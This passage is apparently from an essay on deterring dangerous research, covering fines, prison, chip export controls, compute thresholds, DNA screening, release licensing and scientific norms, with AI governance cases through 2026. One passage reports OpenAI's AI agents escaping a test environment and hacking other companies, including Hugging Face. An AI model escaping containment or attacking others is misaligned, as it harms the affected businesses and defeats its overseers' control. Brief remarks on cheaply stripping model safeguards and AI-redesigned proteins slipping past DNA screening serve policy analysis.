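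An early draft of *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) includes an eleventh centre, where the fine made no difference. It is presumably one of the two centres that the published version omits because of incomplete records. Including it would lower the average during the fines from about 16 to 15, still almost double the starting level. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), lateness rose again in another ten-centre trial, most among families who had often been late before.

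Other evidence suggests the effect depends on how the fine works. In a later online survey about the day-care situation, respondents said a fine would make them late less often. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examines the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The study had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

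Payments for accepting a burden can backfire too. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 people living near a possible site for a nuclear waste store in central Switzerland (*The Cost of Price Incentives*, 1997). Of these, 50.8% said they would accept the store in their community. When the interviewers added a yearly payment of between $2,175 and $6,525 per person, acceptance fell to 24.6%. The interviewers then offered more to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

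But these were answers to a hypothetical question, and some people may have refused in the hope of a better offer. Voters in the village of Wolfenschiessen accepted the nuclear waste store at a meeting in 1994, after the developer had offered compensation, although the canton's voters blocked it a year later. *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomised choice experiment that payments combined with a local referendum could overcome this kind of opposition. People may object less to being offered money when they also get to decide whether the project goes ahead.

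Small fines are most likely to backfire on people who already feel a duty. In the example above, a $1 million fine adds 10 units of deterrence. If it also convinces a researcher that releasing the model is acceptable for a price, it removes guilt that provided 20 units of deterrence, and the release becomes more likely. A $100 million fine could hardly backfire this way unless the researcher were unable to pay it. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, who differ from the parents in many ways.

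### The scientist who went to prison

Prison takes away years that wealth cannot replace, so it should also deter people who don't care about money. The best-known recent case in science is He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, China. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. A third edited child was born later.

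There is good evidence that He wanted to be famous. Cohen (2019) reports in *The Untold Story of the ‘Circle of Trust’* that He had hired a public relations specialist, who later listed about 60 outsiders who had known or suspected what He was doing before the news came out. The historian Matthew Cobb told the Science History Institute's podcast that He expected a Nobel Prize. Even after prison, he asked a journalist to introduce him as a "gene editing pioneer", according to The Spectator's *‘They don’t want me to rise again’* (2025).

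He Jiankui may also have wanted money. The court found that he and two colleagues acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019) adds that he had learned the technique could be profitable and forged ethics documents. Cheng (2019) compares him to Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, rather than to Dr Frankenstein.

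The court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. In the example's units, the fine is 43, less than the 100 units of prestige and curiosity, even if he had been certain to pay it. A prison term with a 10% chance of being imposed would have to be as bad as losing $10 million to outweigh those motives. But a scientist who wants fame has to reveal what they did, which pushes q, the chance of punishment, close to 1, and then a term as bad as losing $1 million is enough. Prison should therefore work better against people who want public credit than against people content to leak a model anonymously.

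He Jiankui's case does not test this well, because he probably did not expect prison. China had rules against what he did, but the court had to convict him of practising medicine illegally. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself only later, with a sentence of up to seven years, according to the Genetic Literacy Project (2024).

Prison interrupted his career but did not change his ambition. In February 2023 Hong Kong gave him a work visa for top talent, then revoked it within days (Fortune, 2023). By 2024 Chinese and American companies were funding his research on genetic diseases. He said he had refused offers from some backers to send him to countries with lax rules to continue his earlier work. By January 2026 he had a laboratory in Beijing and $7 million from private donors, and wanted to edit embryos to prevent Alzheimer's disease, according to Slashdot's *He Went To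 Prison for Gene-Editing Babies*. He planned to hold the human trials in South Africa because China forbids them, so the law now seems to affect where he works more than what he wants to do.

Nobody is publicly known to have produced more gene-edited babies since. Fear of prison may be one reason, but the technique was also unsafe, and other scientists had condemned him. Interest has since returned. Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) covered the first company to announce plans for edited babies. In June 2026, scientists reported editing single-cell human embryos for research, and *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) describes their colleagues' worries.

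He Jiankui's prison sentence does not seem to have made other Chinese researchers more open about risk. *What China's Gene-Editing Deaths Reveal About Its Biotech Industry* (Qiu, 2026) describes a young girl who died within days of receiving an experimental gene therapy in March 2025. Her parents had paid $860,000 for it. The team later published its preclinical findings in *Nature* without mentioning her death. A hospital had approved the treatment, though, so the researchers had less reason than He to fear prison.

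### Chips

To build a model, a developer has to both want to and be able to. If the work costs C and the developer can raise W, the developer can do it only when C is no more than W, however much they would enjoy it. Input control raises C or makes the input unavailable at any price, so it works without anyone having to measure a, P or K.

Advanced AI chips are convenient to control because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced chips to China, though it has changed the limits several times. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that chips rather than money were holding the company back, so the restrictions had constrained someone whom a fine would probably not have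 deterred.

Smugglers get around export controls by shipping chips through other countries. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and Huawei makes its own. Export controls do little to restrain a state that can supply itself with chips, and they don't restrain the state that imposes them.

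Chip bans still raise costs and cause delay. But the best Chinese open-weight models are close behind the best public closed ones, so the delay may be short. A ban also gives the target country a reason to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the ban useless.

### Computing thresholds and cloud checks

Regulators who don't want to control every chip can concentrate on the largest training runs. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and its developer then has to notify the Commission and meet extra duties on testing and security. The threshold in California's law is 10^26. A common estimate of the number of calculations is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that is about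 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

Training is becoming more efficient, so developers can train increasingly capable models while staying below a fixed computing threshold. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 calculations to train today would take 10^25 after about 27 months. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model use more computing on each answer, and the training total doesn't fully reflect either method. Lowering the threshold would cover these models, but also many harmless ones.

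A threshold only determines who has to follow the rules. If the penalty for ignoring them is a fine, whether it deters an actor again depends on that actor's motives and assets. Cloud companies, which rent out computers, could enforce the threshold more directly by checking who their customers are and refusing to run large jobs for those without permission. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training large models.

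A cloud company can recognise a large training run from its billing records without reading the customer's code. A leading AI chip of 2023 could in theory do about 10^15 calculations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days would do about 3 × 10^25 calculations. A hobbyist who rented eight for a month would use less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, so the checks need not affect hobbyists. But a laboratory with 140,000 smuggled chips of this type could cross the threshold in about two days without renting any from a cloud company.

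Customers can evade cloud checks by splitting a job between several companies or renting through a shell company, and the biggest laboratories and governments have their own data centres. The checks also cannot stop people from altering weights that are already public. Removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that the job would look like any other small experiment.

### Screening what people order

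Even when a dangerous model's weights are public, a government could still control what someone needs to act on the model's advice. A person who asks an AI model how to make a virus still has to obtain the DNA, and most laboratories order it from companies that make it, as the Canadian team did for horsepox. Many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a good reason to place it. These checks can stop a hobbyist with no interest in money as easily as a criminal who wants a ransom.

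Suppliers' checks vary, and customers can disguise their orders. In 2023 a team at MIT led by Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues showed that AI can redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often misses them. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The remaining 3% would matter a great deal if an attacker could place many orders.

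A state can avoid DNA screening by making its own DNA, and benchtop machines may eventually let smaller groups do the same. Screening also doesn't prevent harms that need no physical material, such as cyberattacks.

### Permission to release

A licence requires the developer to get permission before acting, so the government doesn't have to catch anyone afterwards. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains that it directed national security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, then design a process for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The order gave the government up to 30 days' access before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's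 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5, but the withdrawal also affected Americans. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

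Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued the same in June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Developers therefore have to guess which models need approval and how to get it.

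The June order to Anthropic, a wealthy company with an official mission to make AI safe, worked quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it could switch off. It would have worked just as well on a company that ran its models the same way but cared only about profit or fame. The government could not have withdrawn an open-weight model like this, and it cannot stop foreign developers from publishing more of them. Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese competitors.

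Requiring permission to release a model also comes too late to prevent some of the danger. A laboratory barred from selling a model can still build it, study it and use it to develop the next one. In the rule's terms, refusing a release removes M and most of P but leaves K, so a laboratory driven by curiosity would still have a reason to train the model. Preventing that would require a licence for training and a way to check what happens inside the data centre.

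### Harmless work and concentrated power

Most people who want powerful chips, DNA or AI models mean no harm, but input control burdens them too. The June withdrawal kept ordinary users from two models for 19 days, and the freeze on risky virus research stopped tuberculosis studies that reviewers considered safe. Large companies can hire lawyers and wait for a licence, while a university group's grant may run out before the licence arrives. Rules meant to restrain the most powerful laboratories could therefore leave them with fewer competitors.

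Licensing also gives power to whoever issues the licences. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June action "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its models. This is a guess about motive, but it is hard to disprove when officials publish no criteria. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a wider habit of governing by broad discretion. An official who wants national glory could also use a licence to favour a national champion, regardless of the risk.

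Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce this danger. They would also slow decisions, and ordinary rule-making can take longer than a model stays at the frontier. High thresholds help by exempting nearly all universities and hobbyists, at least until dangerous abilities become cheap to develop. The case for controlling an input is strongest when the harm would be too large for any fine to cover and the input has few harmless users. Controls on chips for the largest training runs come closer to meeting both conditions than a general limit on AI research would.

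The table compares how well each tool would work against four kinds of actor.

| Tool | Company | State | Academic group | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Good if it exceeds the profit, because money buys research | Poor: few bodies can impose or collect one | Fair: the university has assets and can discipline staff | Poor: they can lose only what they own |
| Prison | Fair: works on executives whom prosecutors can link to the offence | Poor: leaders control their own police | Good if they want credit, because they have to publish | Fair if named, poor if anonymous |
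| Chip export controls | Good abroad, apart from smuggling and rented chips | Fair until it makes its own | Good abroad, but most of the work stopped is harmless | Poor: adapting public weights takes few chips |
| Thresholds and cloud checks | Fair: large runs are visible, but big laboratories own data centres | Poor: it uses its own computers | Poor: its runs are usually too small | Poor: their runs are far too small |
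| DNA screening | Good if every supplier screens well | Poor: it can make its own DNA | Good: it usually orders from suppliers | Good until bench-top machines are easy to get |
| Release permission | Good for models it hosts, but internal use continues | Poor: it gives itself permission | Good before release, because the university can enforce it | Poor: they can upload weights without asking |

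## Using credit and professional standing to restrain research

Fines, prison sentences and licences require a government, but scientists can help restrain research themselves by changing what earns their respect. Scientists who work for recognition want their colleagues' good opinion, so those colleagues can admire people who withhold a dangerous result, or make sure they still get credit for it.

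Suppose a scientist who cares only about prestige has finished a dangerous experiment. Publishing now would bring prestige P. Waiting would bring bP + R, where b is the share of the credit that survives the delay and R is the admiration earned by waiting. The scientist waits when

R > (1 − b)P

If a rival is sure to publish first and take all the credit, b is 0, and R, colleagues' admiration for the restraint, would have to exceed P, their admiration for the discovery. If a dated record protects nine-tenths of the credit, R has to exceed only a tenth of P. Persuading someone not to run the experiment at all is harder because they would lose both P and K, the satisfaction of finding out, so R would have to exceed P + K.

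### Fission in 1939 and 1940

In January 1939 physicists in New York heard that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might follow, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had feared such a reaction for years. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had already urged physicists in Britain to share dangerous results only among themselves. He had also patented his ideas to control their use, which made colleagues suspect he wanted money.

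Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's new request for secrecy with "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was one of the few that could do the crucial experiment. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had asked that nothing be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. According to Weart, the letter was vaguer and mostly told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans agreed on anything, but weeks passed without one. Fermi also wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention that anyone wanted to keep it quiet. In March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

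Szilard had by then persuaded Fermi to delay Columbia's own papers. On 31 March, Szilard and his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a specific plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a competing group in Washington.

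Joliot replied that the plan was reasonable but "comes too late". A news service had wrongly reported that Americans had announced the same result. He also disliked secrecy on principle. His group doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French would lose the credit, and perhaps the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. On 22 April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

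Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, tried again in the spring of 1940. He had just joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat on a committee of its National Research Council. He asked journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it, and his committee then decided by post which ones to hold back. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks American journals had stopped printing sensitive work on fission, though nobody had ordered them to. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Smyth congratulated the scientists on their complete cooperation and hoped the authors would still get "proper professional credit".

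Breit probably succeeded more because of the war than because he protected priority, which Szilard's plan of 1939 would also have done. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier. Breit also had an official position, whereas Szilard had no job, and he needed far fewer people to agree. Physicists in France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through one journal, the *Physical Review*. An author who held a paper back could therefore be fairly sure that nobody else would print the same result. The French had no such assurance in 1939, so they had reason to think that b was low whatever date the journal wrote on their manuscript.

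Szilard thought that recording the submission dates of withheld papers would not be enough for young physicists. He told a government committee that people who had not yet made a name for themselves should not have to give up publication without compensation, and suggested a fund to top up their salaries. The committee did almost nothing. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, held back his doctoral thesis anyway.

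The secrecy came just in time to cover Anderson and Fermi's important finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used to build a reactor. Fermi wanted to publish and lost his temper with Szilard, but Columbia's George Pegram asked him to keep the result secret. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

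But the physicists restricted publication, not research. They kept the results from Germany and used them to build an American bomb. Withholding the results did little to frustrate their curiosity, because they already had those answers and could keep looking for more.

### Protecting people who come second

Some journals now protect scientists whose rivals publish first. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has let scientists submit a study within six months of a rival's publication without considering it less novel. EMBO Press, which publishes several biology journals, doesn't treat similar findings published while a paper is under review as a reason to reject it. In Hill and Stein's model of races, such policies raise the loser's share of the credit, which should give everyone less reason to hurry. No one seems to have measured whether scientists who know about these policies work more slowly or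 more carefully.

These policies would have little effect on AI companies, which announce their most important results on their own websites. A company could protect its claim to have been first with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from the code, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it matches. A laboratory that found a dangerous technique could post the code immediately and the details once defences were ready. This would prove when it had the result, but not that the result was correct, and it wouldn't help a company that wants immediate publicity.

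### Asilomar and mirror life

Biologists went further than the fission physicists and agreed to stop some experiments. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking everyone to postpone experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria.

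As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments likely to be more dangerous. Besides admiration, they were influenced by lawyers, who warned them on the last evening that they could be liable for an accident. By several accounts, this made the scientists take the decision more seriously. The next year the US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the scientists it funded. Berg lost very little by waiting, and in 1980 he shared a Nobel prize, partly for his work on recombinant DNA.

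In December 2024, 38 scientists made a similar appeal about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things overwhelmingly use only one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) called for a broad discussion of what to do. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that they wanted a ban on research that could lead to such an organism.

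Some of the 38 scientists who warned against creating mirror life had spent years working towards it, as two of them wrote for Think Global Health. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell and changed direction in 2023, according to Common Dreams. A warning from someone like her is hard to dismiss as ignorance or envy, since she gave up prestige and knowledge she might have gained.

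Both appeals also came early, before companies had products to defend or careers depended on the forbidden experiments. Few laboratories could do the work, so the scientists could reach most of the people who mattered. The influenza researchers who paused in 2012 had already made their viruses, whereas Berg's colleagues gave up experiments they could have run that month, though they could resume most of them within a year. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, and experts expect that to take another 10 to 30 years. Giving up a prize that distant is much easier, so the mirror-life appeal won't be properly tested until somebody is close to making one.

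### Two years of restraint on mirror life

According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), nobody is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a project aiming to make mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had backed related work. Several American funders have since refused to support research aimed at making such cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). At a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks.

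A biologist who still wanted to make a mirror cell would now struggle to get a grant as well as colleagues' approval. The norm has therefore partly turned into input control, and it is hard to tell whether disapproval or lack of funding is holding people back.

Governments have moved more slowly. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but major scientific bodies had not adopted one by February 2026. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, said that not doing research aimed directly at creating mirror life was "a simple ask". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could lead to stronger government action. By July an American and a Chinese organisation had jointly called for such organisms never to be created, and the British government had promised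 to work on the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026). In November *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) still described mirror life as hypothetical.

Deciding where to draw the line will be harder than agreeing that there should be one. Mirror versions of single molecules can't reproduce and could serve as long-lasting drugs, so almost everyone wants that research to continue. A mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, could make those drugs cheaper to produce, but it would remove one of the biggest obstacles to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one. He says he could accept it if scientists never put it in a cell, though that would depend on whoever had the ribosome next.

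Some participants at a Geneva meeting in June 2026 asked whose worries had set the agenda. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) reports that public funders paid for the early science, while philanthropies and networks concerned with human extinction have supported much of the campaign against mirror life. The source of that support doesn't make the warning wrong, but a few respected people can persuade a field to abandon useful work as well as dangerous work. Fady wants scientists to test whether immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria, which they could do without making any. Testing this early would be worthwhile because a norm based on a mistaken fear may be hard to undo once people have won admiration for defending it.

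### GPT-2 and the impact statements

OpenAI tried to create a norm of caution in 2019 by releasing GPT-2 in stages. It published a small version in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model in November. Some researchers praised the company for taking misuse seriously. Many others mocked the idea that the model was dangerous, or accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine learning research at Nvidia, accused it of spreading hype and fear and making its work harder to reproduce. Among many of its peers, then, OpenAI gained little credit for its caution or even lost standing.

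The argument persuaded Connor Leahy, the student who decided not to release his own copy of GPT-2. The norm did not last long elsewhere. In September 2019, the software company Salesforce released a language model slightly larger than the full GPT-2, two months before OpenAI published that version. OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights the following year, but it was also selling access to the model, so that decision is poor evidence of a norm of caution. Since then, companies that withhold their models' weights have usually had a product to sell.

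Release can also bring much more recognition than restraint. Anna Koivuniemi of Google DeepMind told the Geneva meeting that the company had consulted 50 scientists before deciding to share the results of AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Three million scientists have since used AlphaFold, and its makers won a Nobel prize for it. If the company wisely held back a dangerous biological model, few people would know how good the model was.

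In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the possible benefits and harms of their work. This might have let researchers compete for a reputation for honesty about risk. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that a sample of these statements covered subjects from privacy to the environment but varied widely in how specific they were. For *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives and clearer guidance. By then the conference had replaced the statements with a checklist.

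Both studies examined what authors wrote, and neither measured whether anyone changed or abandoned a project. There was little reason to expect that anyone would, because authors wrote the statements after finishing the research. They also wanted reviewers to accept the work, so a frank account of its dangers could only hurt their chances.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated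 model development* (2026). By early August it had 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the signatories.

Unlike Adamala, the letter's signatories didn't have to give up any research. They also ran little risk of offending their employers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's response, which said the world would at some point need to pace AI. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how much any of the signatories would sacrifice. But when a chief executive and a rival's chief scientist sign the same letter, a junior researcher can raise the subject without seeming eccentric. That may be useful, though nobody has measured the effect.

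The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face. Both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated such incidents, partly in response to their employees' concerns, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). His explanation is more convincing than employees' concerns, since a company whose agents have just attacked another business has many reasons to pause and investigate. By 28 August OpenAI was training a new model, significantly more powerful than any it had released.

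### Resignations and Bengio's appeal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, having worked on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Revkin (2026) reprints his note in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed parts of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, agreed that staff earnestly believed AI could kill everyone. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

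Joe Benton had recently left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. He argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

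On 8 October Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Bengio helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, and he was addressing people he had trained or whose training had drawn on his work. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (Bengio, 2026), he admitted that he had once believed "what I needed to believe" in order to keep doing research he loved. He could also offer them a place at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which had just won more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany. Bengio would gain from recruiting them, but researchers who leave for a respected rival project can keep pursuing their curiosity and keep much of their standing, both of which they might lose if they simply resigned.

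There don't seem to be any published figures on whether these resignations or Bengio's appeal made people less willing to work for the frontier companies. A useful study would compare the share of job offers that researchers accepted before and after September, both at the frontier companies and at other technology companies. Even then, it would be hard to separate Coxon's influence from that of the hacking incidents, which frightened many of the same people.

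OpenAI did stop one release, shelving its GPT-6.1 Astra model in late September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. The company's safety chief attributed the decision to poor results in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Staff concern may have made a bad result harder to ignore, but nobody has shown that it did.

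### When caution costs standing

Colleagues can reward people for defying calls for caution as readily as for heeding them. Jasmine Sun describes "doomer" as the lowest-status label among Silicon Valley's founders and investors. She told 80,000 Hours that people there treat those who want to slow AI as opponents of progress who would have prevented the Industrial Revolution. They admire start-ups like Mechanize, which advertises that it will automate all human labour, and Cluely, whose slogan was "Cheat on everything". On her account, R in the inequality above is negative in this community, so even someone who would lose none of the credit by waiting has a reason to go ahead.

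Marks's remark about senior staff fits Sun's view that the label "doomer" matters less inside the laboratories. It does more damage in Washington, where opponents of regulation have used it to link AI safety with left-wing politics, and in journalism, where colleagues may mock a reporter who takes extinction seriously. People in these two fields are the best placed to criticise the laboratories from outside, and they earn much less than the people inside. Sun gave the interview on 4 June, according to Qureshi, before the Hugging Face breach and the employees' letter. The insult may be less effective now, but the change would be hard to measure because Sun's evidence came from conversations rather than a survey.

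A norm also works only on people who want the approval of those who uphold it. Nearly everyone whose approval He Jiankui wanted was against editing babies, but he expected them to admire him once he had succeeded. One group outside the agreement can undo everyone else's restraint, as Joliot's did in 1939 and as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Fission secrecy recovered because the war had already stopped physicists in other countries from publishing. AI developers answer to several audiences that want different things. An American researcher might lose friends by publishing the weights of a dangerous model, while Liang Wenfeng sees publishing DeepSeek's models as a way to earn respect.
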